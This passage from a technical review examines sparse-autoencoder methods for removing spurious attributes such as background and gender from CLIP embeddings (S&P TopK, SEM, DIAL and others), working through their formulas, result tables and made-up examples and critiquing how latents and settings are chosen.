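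$$L = \mathrm{ce}(\hat y, y) + \mathrm{ce}(\hat c, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert + 50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_c)$$

where $\mathrm{ce}$ is the usual classification loss for the bird label $y$ and the background label $c$, and HSIC measures how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. In the Waterbirds training set, bird and background go together, so two accurate parts would depend on each other too. Darbinyan and colleagues avoided this by repeating images from the rare groups until all four were the same size.

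With a ResNet-50, a linear classifier on the full representation had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. A classifier on $z_y$ alone reached 78.7%, and one on its 20 main directions of variation reached 81.7%, close to the 82.9% of a classifier trained on images with balanced backgrounds. Removing individual entries of the original representation gave only 67.7%, even though Darbinyan and colleagues used an outline of each bird to help choose them.

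The network is not sparse and was not tested on CLIP. It also separates only the attribute it was trained for, whereas a single SAE trained without labels can be used for many attributes.

### Ablating CLIP latents one layer at a time

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on the output of each of the 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32's image encoder. They split the training images into those with the spurious attribute ($D_A$) and those without it ($D_{\bar A}$), and at each layer selected the latents

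$$F = \{\, j : \operatorname{avg}_{D_A} z_j > \operatorname{avg}_{D_{\bar A}} z_j + \tau \,\}$$

They then ablated these latents at that layer only, let the remaining layers run as usual, and used the resulting embedding for zero-shot classification.

The threshold $\tau$ also depends on labels. Joseph and colleagues tried values from $10^{-6}$ to 1 on a validation set. Under a strict rule, they chose the threshold that maximised both overall and worst-group accuracy. They also used a relaxed rule that prioritised the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%.

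Their version of CelebA uses gender as the class and blond hair as the spurious attribute, the reverse of the usual set-up, so the CelebA numbers are not comparable with those in most other papers. Each cell below gives overall accuracy and then worst-group accuracy on the test set, in percent, for the SAE with the best worst-group accuracy at that layer.

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
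|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 92.8 / 77.8 | 92.8 / 77.8 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 0 | 93.2 / 79.4 | 93.6 / 81.7 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 1 | 92.9 / 78.9 | 93.3 / 80.6 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 69.7 / 30.8 |
| 2 | 93.5 / 79.4 | 93.9 / 82.8 | 69.0 / 24.6 | 69.0 / 24.6 |
| 3 | 93.1 / 78.9 | 94.0 / 83.3 | 69.5 / 24.1 | 68.9 / 34.0 |
| 4 | 93.2 / 80.0 | 93.2 / 80.6 | 68.9 / 23.2 | 70.2 / 27.7 |
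| 5 | 93.2 / 78.9 | 93.6 / 80.6 | 69.1 / 22.7 | 70.1 / 36.6 |
| 6 | 93.2 / 80.0 | 93.5 / 81.1 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 70.0 / 33.2 |
| 7 | 93.6 / 81.1 | 94.0 / 84.4 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 70.6 / 28.7 |
| 8 | 93.5 / 81.1 | 94.2 / 85.6 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 71.3 / 24.9 |
| 9 | 93.1 / 79.4 | 94.7 / 86.7 | 70.2 / 22.7 | 70.2 / 22.7 |
| 10 | 93.5 / 80.0 | 94.2 / 83.9 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 11 | 93.3 / 80.6 | 94.3 / 83.3 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 69.1 / 23.8 |

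The best gains under the strict rule are only 3.3 points on CelebA and 2.2 on Waterbirds. The relaxed rule raises them to 8.9 and 14.2 points without lowering overall accuracy, but the 36.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds is still worse than guessing.

The gains are real but probably somewhat inflated. Ablating random latents changed worst-group accuracy by at most about one point, so the choice of latents matters. However, the table shows only the best of several SAEs at each layer, picked by test results. The worst-group accuracies on CelebA are all multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has only 180 images, and the strict rule's best gain would then be six more correct answers. Thresholds from the validation set also did not always carry over. At layer 1, the relaxed rule lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 19.2% with an SAE trained on Waterbirds images.

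Joseph and colleagues suggest that early layers are best for removing something diffuse, like a background, before it mixes with other content, and that later layers are best for something localised, like hair. The evidence is weak, because the best layer for Waterbirds moves from 2 to 5 when the rule changes.

The selection rule may explain why Waterbirds improves so little. In the training set, about 85% of images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with under 2% of those with a land background. A latent for the shape of a waterbird, with an activation of 1 on every waterbird image and 0 on all others, would have an average activation 0.84 higher over water than over land. A perfect water latent would have a difference of 1, so a threshold low enough to select weaker water latents would also select the waterbird latent. Comparing water and land images within each class would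 avoid this, and the necessary labels are available.

Joseph and colleagues got a cleaner comparison with typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. They added words to ImageNet pictures themselves, so they didn't have to label any by hand, and the two sets differed only in the added text. They selected 495 latents in the last layer, some of them because their decoder directions resembled those of latents already chosen. Ablating all 495 raised accuracy on three test sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points.

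### Three rules for choosing latents in S&P TopK

S&P TopK, short for "select and project", removes gender from image embeddings before a search. Bărbălau and colleagues used half the images as a reference set with gender labels and compared three rules for ranking latents. All three use a latent's score before the activation function, so images where the latent is inactive also affect its ranking.

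- **Linear probe.** Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the latents' scores, and rank the latents by the size of their weights.
- **CLIP score.** Compute each image's similarity to a prompt that names a gender, and rank the latents by how well their scores correlate with it. This ranking needs the words "male" and "female" but no image labels.
- **Stylist.** For each latent, measure the Wasserstein distance between its scores on men and on women, which is the smallest average distance the values in one set have to move to match the other set.

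Stylist can find differences between groups that don't show up in the averages. If a latent scores 0 and 2 on two men and 1 and 1 on two women, the averages are equal, so the rule of Joseph and colleagues would ignore it, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores is 1.

Whichever rule they used, Bărbălau and colleagues kept the top 16 latents. They then trained a second linear classifier to predict gender from these 16 scores alone. If $a_j$ is its weight for latent $j$ and $w_j$ is the latent's encoder direction, the row of $W_{enc}$ that computes its score, the gender axis and the edited embedding are

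$$v = \sum_{j} a_j w_j, \qquad e' = e - \frac{v^\top e}{v^\top v}\, v$$

Bărbălau and colleagues call the weighted sum "interpolation". Without it, the projection removes all 16 encoder directions, which takes out much more. They argue that SAEs have no latents for "male" and "female", only for combinations like "human and male". Suppose two latents have encoder directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, where the first coordinate stands for human and the second for gender. Removing both directions removes both coordinates. With weights of 1 and −1, the sum is $(0, 2)$, and removing that direction leaves the human coordinate unchanged.

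### What detects an attribute and what writes it

Most SAE methods use decoder directions for editing, while S&P TopK uses encoder directions. Liu and Deng (2026) describe the difference for language models in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. The encoder direction determines whether an input activates the latent, and the decoder direction is what an active latent adds to the reconstruction. Ablating a latent is equivalent to subtracting its activation times its decoder direction.

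The two directions can differ because a good detector has to ignore other content. In the made-up example from the first section, water has the decoder direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ and waterbird shape has $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$. A waterbird with shape at 0.5 and water at 0.7 has the embedding $(0,\ 0.92,\ 0.56)$. Its dot product with the water direction is 1.0, which is too high because the bird contributes to it. An encoder direction of $(0,\ 0,\ 1.25)$ gives the correct 0.7, since it is at right angles to the bird. Removing water in three ways gives:

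| Method | Edited embedding |
|---|---|
| Ablate the water latent | (0, 0.50, 0) |
| Project out its decoder direction | (0, 0.32, −0.24) |
| Project out its encoder direction | (0, 0.92, 0) |

As in the first section, ablation keeps the bird intact if the activation is correct, but projecting out the decoder direction does not. Projecting out the encoder direction keeps the bird but leaves the part of water that overlaps with the bird. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise don't expect encoder weights to represent a concept cleanly, because a detector may reflect more than the signal of interest.

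Ablation and projection also treat images without the attribute differently. Ablating a latent for men changes only the embeddings where that latent is active, so women's embeddings stay mostly unchanged. Projection sets every image's value along the chosen axis to zero, which removes the difference between men and women on that axis. However, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) warns that projection can also remove content the task needs when the attribute and the task are entangled.

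### Results on CelebA

Bărbălau and colleagues searched CelebA by hair colour and measured gender bias in the top 500 images. Each table cell gives the KL divergence (lower is fairer), then the worst-group ROC-AUC (higher means a better search). Without intervention, the values are 0.114 and 0.755. For ablation, they subtracted the selected latents' contributions from the original embedding, so the SAE's reconstruction error did not affect the result.

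| Removal | CLIP score | Linear probe | Stylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.101 / 0.748 | 0.260 / 0.521 | 0.061 / 0.528 |
| Decoder projection | 0.096 / 0.750 | 0.083 / 0.655 | 0.067 / 0.652 |
| Encoder projection | 0.165 / 0.744 | 0.056 / 0.632 | 0.035 / 0.629 |
| Decoder projection, interpolated | 0.130 / 0.756 | 0.103 / 0.753 | 0.099 / 0.752 |
| Encoder projection, interpolated | 0.123 / 0.753 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.079 / 0.752 |

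The paper's main table doesn't give the selection rule for the result of 0.165, but the appendix identifies it as the CLIP-score rule. Bărbălau and colleagues conclude that this rule fails to find the relevant latents. On CelebA, it reduced bias slightly in two of five cases and increased it in the other three. On FairFace, it did much worse with encoder projection, raising the KL divergence from 0.130 to 0.346. This failure matters for methods without labels because the CLIP-score rule is the only one of the three that can rank latents without them. DIAL uses pseudo-labels instead.

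Neither of the other two rules is always better. With encoder projection, Stylist did better than the linear probe on CelebA (0.035 against 0.056) but slightly worse on FairFace (0.048 against 0.042).

The lowest KL divergence, 0.035, comes with a large drop in ROC-AUC, so part of the improvement probably comes from a worse search. Bărbălau and colleagues call the interpolated version of the same method S&P TopK. Its KL divergence is 0.079, about 30% below the starting value, and its ROC-AUC is almost unchanged.

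The standard way to debias with an SAE, a linear probe followed by ablation, made retrieval less fair than no intervention, with a KL divergence of 0.260 compared with 0.114. Its ROC-AUC of 0.521 is close to chance, so the ablation also removed much of the information about hair. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so latents for blond hair help to predict gender, and the probe may have selected some of them. But the KL divergence varied a lot between the five splits of the data, and the reported interval, 0.260 ± 0.154, just includes 0.114. Ablation seems unreliable rather than harmful in general, because the same ablation with Stylist selection lowered the KL divergence to 0.061, and on FairFace the standard method lowered it from 0.130 to 0.057.

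Bărbălau and colleagues report that S&P TopK improves on standard SAE debiasing by a factor of up to 3.2, but that figure comes from comparing 0.079 with 0.260 for two methods that differ in selection, removal and interpolation. The advantage of encoder directions is less consistent than the paper suggests. Encoder projection had a lower KL divergence than decoder projection in four of the six comparisons in the table, and the two were nearly equal with a linear probe and interpolation.

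### What the SAE adds to the labels

With gender labels, one could skip the SAE, train a linear classifier on the embeddings and project out its weight vector. When Bărbălau and colleagues tried this on CelebA, the KL divergence rose to 0.146. S&P TopK learns its axis from the same labels but can use only combinations of 16 encoder directions. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that this restriction keeps the axis from picking up properties that only correlate with gender in the reference images. The choice of directions also matters, since using 16 latents chosen by CLIP score gave a KL divergence of 0.123. The comparison with the linear classifier is the paper's best evidence that an SAE is useful even when labels are available.

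But methods that edit the query are strong competitors. OrthoProj makes the query's text embedding orthogonal to the embeddings of prompts that name a gender. It needs no image labels and had a KL divergence of 0.071 on CelebA, slightly lower than S&P TopK, but 0.340 on FairFace, far worse than no intervention. Gerych and colleagues' method, which needs labelled images, reached 0.019 on CelebA and 0.010 on FairFace. Combining it with S&P TopK lowered these values to 0.010 and 0.008, although the FairFace difference is within the margin of error. S&P TopK has the practical advantage of editing the images once, without knowing what people will search for.

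## SEM: editing the text embedding instead of the image embedding

OrthoProj matched S&P TopK on CelebA without changing the image embeddings. Editing only the text embeddings can work because a similarity score depends on both the text and image embeddings. In zero-shot classification, the text embeddings are the classifier's weights. If the "waterbird" embedding has a component along the water direction, a lake in the photograph raises the "waterbird" score. Removing that component from the text embedding prevents this, even though the image embedding still encodes the lake.

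In the made-up example of a landbird over water, the "waterbird" text embedding is $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and the water direction is $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting out the water direction and rescaling to length one gives $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$. The cosine between "waterbird" and the image falls from 0.77 to 0, while the cosine for "landbird" stays at 0.60, so the model correctly predicts "landbird".

### What a text edit leaves in place

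*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) measured how similar CLIP's embeddings of class prompts are to its embeddings of background prompts. The landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a land prompt and 0.66 with a water prompt, while the waterbird prompt had 0.65 and 0.70. Projecting the background prompts out of the class prompt embeddings raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 48.1%, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. A calibrated version, Orth-Cali, also pulls together the embeddings of prompts that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". It reached 74.0%. Neither version needs any images.

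SEM leaves the image embeddings unchanged. Anyone who has them can still train a classifier to predict gender from them, and a search that compares images with each other is as biased as before.

Removing the gender direction may not be enough, even for text queries. Gerych and colleagues point out that a query at right angles to the words for gender can still be closer, on average, to images of one gender. For example, if photographs of female nurses show a uniform more often than photographs of male nurses, "nurse" will still match the photographs of women better. Their method therefore adds a second step, which requires gender labels. It takes the reference images most similar to the query, averages their embeddings separately for men and women, and moves the query just far enough to be equally similar to both averages.

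### Scoring the latents of a query

*SEM* (Sparse Embedding Modulation; Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) edits the query's latents instead of projecting out a direction. It uses a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the text embeddings of 8.5 million captions. Training on text avoids a problem Zaigrajew and colleagues found, that an SAE trained on images fits captions poorly. The SAE is trained once for each CLIP model, which takes about an hour and a half on one GPU.

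The method compares the query with 328 neutral prompts about varied scenes, animals, objects and activities. Let $z_j(t)$ be the activation of latent $j$ on text $t$. For a query $q$ and the set of neutral prompts $N$, the content score is

$$C_j = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{n \in N} \mathbf{1}\left[z_j(q) > z_j(n)\right]$$

This is a percentile rank, the share of neutral prompts on which the latent is less active than on the query.

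To score bias, SEM uses 20 prompts for each value $a$ of the attribute, such as "male" and "female", and takes the latent's median activation on each set. The general score $G_j^a$ is the share of neutral prompts on which the latent is less active than this median. The specific score $S_j^a$ is the same share among the prompts for the other values of the attribute. The bias score is

$$B_j = \max_a\, \min(G_j^a,\, S_j^a)$$

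Taking the minimum matters for a latent like "person", which is more active on prompts about men than on most neutral prompts, but just as active on prompts about women. Its general score is high but its specific score is not, so its bias score stays moderate.

The two scores give a modulation coefficient $M_j$ and a new activation $z_j'$:

$$M_j = (1 + C_j - B_j)^2, \qquad z_j' = M_j\, z_j(q) + (1 - M_j)\, \tilde z_j$$

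Here $\tilde z_j$ is the latent's median activation on the neutral prompts. A coefficient below 1 moves the latent towards this neutral value, and one above 1 moves it further away. The SAE then decodes the new activations into the edited text embedding.

Here are made-up scores for three latents and the query "doctor". The general and specific scores are for "male", which gives the "man" latent its highest bias score and ties with "female" for the other two latents.

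| Latent | Activation | Neutral median | $C$ | $G$ | $S$ | $B$ | $M$ | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.90 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.92 | 3.53 |
| Person | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.82 |
| Man | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Cosine similarity depends only on the latents' relative sizes. The "man" latent falls from a third of the strength of "medicine" to 7% of it, nearly all because "medicine" is boosted. "Man" hardly changes because "doctor" activates it more than most neutral prompts do, which gives it a high content score that almost cancels its bias score. This is a weakness in the formula, because a stereotyped query is one that activates such a latent.

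Without the boost, the coefficient would be $(1 - B_j)^2$, and the "man" latent would almost disappear. When Guimard and colleagues tested this version with CLIP ViT-B/16, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 71.1% to 75.0% but lowered it on Waterbirds from 43.3% to 8.1%. This is probably because some latents for water also help represent "waterbird", so removing them removes too much of the information about the class.

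### Three variants and their results

The variants differ in the information they use:

- SEMi gets ten paraphrases of the query and no bias prompts. It replaces each activation with the median over the paraphrases and sets $M_j = C_j^2$, so it can weaken latents but never boost them.
- SEMb gets the bias prompts and the original query, as in the example.
- SEMbi gets both. It uses the paraphrases only to calculate the content score.

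None of the SEM variants uses labelled images, but SEMb and SEMbi need someone to name the spurious attribute. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the prompts. One of its paraphrases for "landbird" describes a bird that lives on land, which brings the spurious attribute back into the query.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. RoboShot is an earlier method in which a language model suggests the harmful properties to project out.

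| Method | CelebA, ViT-B/16 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.2 | 78.0 | 25.0 | 39.6 |
| RoboShot | 69.3 | 81.2 | 26.2 | 48.5 |
| SEMi | 61.0 | 74.4 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Orthogonal projection | 60.9 | 78.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 |
| SEMb | 70.9 | 82.4 | 43.0 | 63.1 |
| Orth-Cali | 61.9 | 81.4 | 37.1 | 48.2 |
| SEMbi | 71.8 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 68.4 |

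SEMbi's gain of almost 29 points on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 is large for a method that sees no images, and it costs less than three points of average accuracy. (The paper's text gives 67.6% instead of 68.4%, but the authors' conference poster agrees with the table.)

The ranking is less clear for CLIP models with ResNet image encoders. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, Orth-Cali reached 70.4%, close to Chuang and colleagues' result, while SEMb reached 57.7% and SEMbi only 52.5%. Adding paraphrases to the bias prompts therefore doesn't always help.

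SEM's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need training for each task. PRISM, which learns a separate projection for every combination of task and bias, did better than SEMbi on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16 (60.3%) and slightly worse with ViT-L/14 (65.7%). For the comparison, Guimard and colleagues trained 972 PRISM models but only four SAEs for SEM.

For retrieval, they searched FairFace with stereotype queries such as "a photo of a criminal" and measured KL divergence in the top 500 images.

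| Method | Race, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 | Gender, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.244 | 0.114 |
| SEMi | 0.170 | 0.087 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.313 | 0.335 | 0.213 | 0.034 |
| SEMb | 0.231 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.097 |
| SEMbi | 0.217 | 0.088 | 0.155 | 0.109 |
| BendVLM, with labelled images | 0.098 | 0.009 | 0.106 | 0.005 |
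| SEMbi, then BendVLM | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.007 |

SEM is more consistent than projection, which made three of the four values either much better or much worse. But BendVLM, the method of Gerych and colleagues, does much better than SEM on gender, which supports their argument that the query also has to be balanced against real images. Running SEMbi before BendVLM improves the results for race further.

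FairFace has no correct answers for "criminal", so these results don't show whether the search is still accurate. Hair-colour queries on CelebA do test accuracy. With ViT-L/14, SEMbi raised the share of correct images in the top 500 from 62.2% to 73.3%, but it also raised the KL divergence for gender (lower is fairer) from 0.148 to 0.168. SEMb raised the share to 69.8% and lowered the divergence slightly, to 0.135.

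### The disentanglement test

Guimard and colleagues justify working with latents by measuring how well an SAE separates a profession from gender or race. They combined 100 professions with 20 sentence templates and each value of gender or race, which gives 4,000 prompts for gender and 14,000 for race. Every profession appears equally often with each value, so gender and race can't be predicted from the profession.

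They first trained a linear probe to predict the profession. Then they trained a second probe to predict the attribute from the first probe's 100 output scores. If the profession probe ignored gender, the second probe could only guess. The disentanglement score is

$$D = 1 - \frac{A_{seq} - A_{chance}}{A_{direct} - A_{chance}}$$

where $A_{seq}$ is the second probe's accuracy, $A_{direct}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the embeddings or latents, and $A_{chance}$ is 1/2 for gender and 1/7 for race. The scores below follow from the reported accuracies.

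| Attribute and model | $A_{seq}$, embeddings | $A_{seq}$, latents | $D$, embeddings | $D$, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ViT-B/16 | 92.3% | 80.0% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Gender, ViT-L/14 | 85.2% | 74.8% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Race, ViT-B/16 | 95.7% | 75.5% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Race, ViT-L/14 | 94.9% | 71.0% | 0.06 | 0.34 |

For gender, the score is 1.7 to 2.6 times higher in the SAE's latents than in the embeddings. For race, it is 5.6 to 5.7 times higher, partly because the embeddings' scores are close to zero. Even with the latents, the second probe identified the correct race out of seven at least 71% of the time.

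The test shows that a profession classifier trained on latents picks up less information about gender and race. It doesn't show that the SAE removed either attribute, because a direct probe on the latents still predicted both with at least 99.6% accuracy. It also doesn't show that any single latent represents gender, since the probes can combine thousands of latents.

Some of the improvement may also come just from the SAE's size, because a probe has many more ways to predict the profession without using gender when it has 16,384 latents instead of the few hundred entries of an embedding. An untrained SAE of the same width would be a good control, especially since Karvonen and colleagues found that one did fairly well on their test of targeted removal. The prompts also name the attribute, as in "a female doctor". Debiasing is harder for a query like "a doctor", whose embedding leans towards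 men even though the query doesn't mention gender.

### What SEMi does without a bias list

SEMi is the only variant that doesn't need the name of the spurious attribute, so it could matter most for unlabelled data. It weakens every latent unless the query activates it more than the neutral prompts do. In the "doctor" example, assuming the paraphrases give the same activations, its coefficients are 0.96 for "medicine", 0.49 for "person" and 0.81 for "man". SEMi therefore weakens "person" far more than "man", whose strength relative to "medicine" falls from 33% to 28%, so an attribute that the query itself evokes largely survives.

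On CelebA with ViT-L/14, SEMi lowered both average and worst-group accuracy compared with unmodified CLIP. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy narrowed from 9.0 to 4.7 points only because average accuracy fell more.

To find out which part of SEMi helps, Guimard and colleagues tested it with the weakening step turned off ($M_j = 1$), and tested the median of the paraphrases' CLIP embeddings without an SAE. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last two show KL divergence for race on FairFace.

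| Version | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 25.0% | 39.6% | 78.0% | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| SEMi | 49.8% | 52.3% | 74.5% | 0.170 | 0.147 |
| No weakening | 21.0% | 35.7% | 64.0% | 0.139 | 0.124 |
| Paraphrases only, no SAE | 56.3% | 40.0% | 55.8% | 0.143 | 0.136 |

For race, the whole improvement comes from paraphrasing the query, and weakening latents makes the results slightly worse. On Waterbirds, weakening latents helps a lot compared with leaving them unchanged. But with ViT-B/16, paraphrasing the prompts without an SAE did even better, raising worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 56.3%. The weakening may therefore mostly repair damage from taking the median in latent space and decoding it.

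SEMi also can't identify which attribute was spurious. A latent that is inactive on the query has a content score of zero, whether it represents tractors, beaches or a property that misleads the classifier on other prompts. The score measures only how strongly a latent is associated with the query, so water probably ranks among the most relevant properties of "waterbird".

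## DIAL: removing a spurious attribute given only its name

SEM edits the query, whereas DIAL (Disentangle, Identify, And Label-free removal), the method of Yalavarthi and colleagues, edits the image embeddings. The user has to name the values of the spurious attribute, such as "male" and "female", but doesn't have to label any images. CLIP predicts which images have the attribute, the SAE supplies the directions to remove, and a search that uses no labels sets how much to remove.

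### Scoring latents with guessed labels

DIAL adapts the score that Karvonen and colleagues used to find the latents for a labelled attribute. That score needs a trained attribute classifier and a set of labelled texts, and DIAL replaces both with CLIP's text encoder. For an attribute value $a$, it compares each image with a prompt that names $a$ and with the negation of that prompt. This splits the images into a positive set $P_a$ and a negative set $N_a$. The score of latent $j$ is

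$$S_j^a = \left(\operatorname{avg}_{P_a} z_j - \operatorname{avg}_{N_a} z_j\right) \cos(d_j, t_a)$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction and $t_a$ is the text embedding of the prompt for $a$. A latent scores high if it is more active on the images that CLIP thinks have the attribute and if its direction resembles the words for it.

In this made-up example, the attribute value is "water background":

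| Latent | Average on "water" images | Average on other images | Cosine with "water" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Waterbird shape | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Boats | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Sky | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Each of the four groups has 100 images, and the latents for water and waterbird shape have an activation of 1 whenever their property is present. CLIP misclassifies 20 landbirds on water as land images and 20 waterbirds on land as water images, so waterbirds make up 60% of the "water" set and 40% of the "land" set. The waterbird shape latent gets a score only because of these errors, since its average activation would be the same in both sets if CLIP classified every background correctly.

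The averages would be equal only because the groups are the same size. In the Waterbirds training set, where Joseph and colleagues compared the same averages, a waterbird latent would score high even with true labels. DIAL uses only the images it has to classify, so it presumably takes its averages over the balanced test set. If bird and background were correlated in those images, DIAL would be more likely to remove information about the bird as well.

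The guesses may also be poor, because CLIP gives a word and its negation similar embeddings. Yalavarthi and colleagues do not report how often CLIP guesses the attribute correctly.

### From scores to a subspace

DIAL keeps the highest-scoring latents until they account for a share $\alpha$ of the total. With the latents sorted by the size of their score, it takes the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} |S_j^a| \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{l} |S_j^a|$$

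The scores in the example add up to 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.65$, DIAL needs a sum of 0.26, so it keeps only the water latent. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it needs 0.36 and keeps the waterbird latent too.

A cut like this adapts to the attribute, since a colored patch may need fewer latents than a land background. In the paper's charts, it works better than a fixed number of latents. But it is sensitive to the many low-scoring latents in a real dictionary, which has 6,144 latents for ViT-L/14. If the example had 6,000 more latents with a score of 0.0001 each, the total would be 1.00, and reaching 65% of it would take 2,504 latents. The embedding has only 768 entries, so 2,504 directions could span the whole space.

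DIAL pools the latents for all values of the attribute, such as "land" and "water", and then prunes the pool. It computes the mean $m$ of the pooled decoder directions and gives each latent the weight

$$w_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\beta \cos(d_j, m)\right)$$

It drops the latents whose weight is below a chosen percentile, multiplies the remaining directions by their weights and puts them into a matrix as columns. QR decomposition then produces a matrix $Q$ whose columns are at right angles, have length one and span the same space. With $\hat e$ for the reconstructed embedding, the edited embedding is

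$$e' = \hat e - \lambda\, Q Q^\top \hat e$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the removal. This is an orthogonal projection along decoder directions, whereas S&P TopK, the method of Bărbălau and colleagues, uses encoder directions.

The weights affect only pruning, not how strongly DIAL removes each direction. Multiplying a column by a positive number does not change the space that the columns span, so weighting the columns does not change $QQ^\top$. The constant $\beta$ does not affect pruning either, because softmax preserves the order of the cosines for any positive $\beta$, and a percentile cutoff depends only on that order.

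The pruning rule is weak when the directions are close to orthogonal, as Yalavarthi and colleagues say they are. If $n$ directions are exactly orthogonal, they all have the same cosine with their mean, $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the rule cannot rank them. In practice, small overlaps between the directions determine which latents stay.

A second made-up example shows what the projection does. The first axis measures bird shape (positive for landbirds, negative for waterbirds), and the second measures water. A landbird over water has the embedding $(0.4,\ 0.9)$. The class text embeddings are $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ for "landbird" and $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ for "waterbird".

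| | Embedding | Dot product with "landbird" | Dot product with "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.4, 0.9) | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Water removed, $\lambda = 0.9$ | (0.4, 0.09) | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Water and shape removed, $\lambda = 0.9$ | (0.04, 0.09) | −0.02 | 0.02 |

CLIP initially misclassifies the bird as a waterbird. Removing 90% of the water component corrects the error, as would removing anything above 41%. The last row shows the result if the waterbird latent is also selected at $\alpha = 0.9$. The two directions span the whole plane, so the edit shortens the embedding without changing its direction, and the prediction stays wrong.

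The number of directions therefore matters, but the paper doesn't report it for any experiment, and it doesn't give the pruning percentile either. Readers can't yet look up either value in the code, because the *DIAL* repository still contained only a "Coming Soon" notice in August 2026.

### Deciding which images to edit

DIAL edits only the images that the bias seems to affect. It gives every image a pseudo-label for its class, and then computes a centroid for each class $c$:

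$$\mu_c = (1 - w)\,\operatorname{avg}_{\hat y_i = c}\, e_i + w\, t_c$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-label of image $i$, $t_c$ is the text embedding of the class, and $w$ sets the weight of the text embedding. DIAL edits an image if its pseudo-label differs from the class of its nearest centroid or from the pseudo-labels of most of its nearest neighbours.

With $w = 1$, the centroid is the class's text embedding. The nearest centroid then belongs to the class that zero-shot classification chose, so the centroid test can't flag anything. Yalavarthi and colleagues used $w = 1$ on CelebA and the FMoW satellite images, so the selection on those datasets depended entirely on the neighbours.

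The two tests can also miss the images that most need editing. If the four groups in the last example lie at $(\pm 0.4,\ \pm 0.9)$, CLIP classifies every image by its background. The "waterbird" centroid is then $(0,\ 0.9)$, the average of all the water images, and it is the centroid nearest to a landbird over water. That image's neighbours all share its pseudo-label, "waterbird", so DIAL would leave it unedited. The tests find errors only where CLIP gives similar images different labels. CLIP probably does this for many real images, since it classifies about a third of even the worst Waterbirds group correctly.

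### Choosing the settings without labels

Instead of tuning on labelled validation data, DIAL tries a grid of values for $\alpha$, $\lambda$, $w$ and the number of neighbours, and chooses the combination that leaves the edited images as neutral as possible between two opposing attribute values. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the text embeddings of "male" and "female", it minimises

$$\operatorname{avg}_i \left|\cos(e_i', t_1) - \cos(e_i', t_2)\right|$$

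over the images it has selected. For FMoW, where the attribute is one of five world regions, the paper doesn't explain how it extends this to more than two values.

In the two-axis example, let the texts for water and land be $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The difference between the cosines is 1.83 for the original landbird, 0.44 after removing 90% of the water, and still 1.83 after removing 90% of both water and shape. The search would therefore correctly choose $\alpha = 0.65$ over $\alpha = 0.9$. But it would also always choose the largest available $\lambda$, because removing all the water brings the difference to zero.

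This gives the search range a lot of influence over the result. The score doesn't reward keeping the bird. In an embedding with more than two axes, removing the bird's shape along with the water would hardly change the score, as long as enough other content remained. The scores for different values of $w$ are also averages over different sets of images, so a value can score best because the images it selects were already nearly neutral.

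The search chose 25 neighbours on FMoW and 10 everywhere else, and $w = 0$ on every dataset except CelebA and FMoW. The other two settings were:

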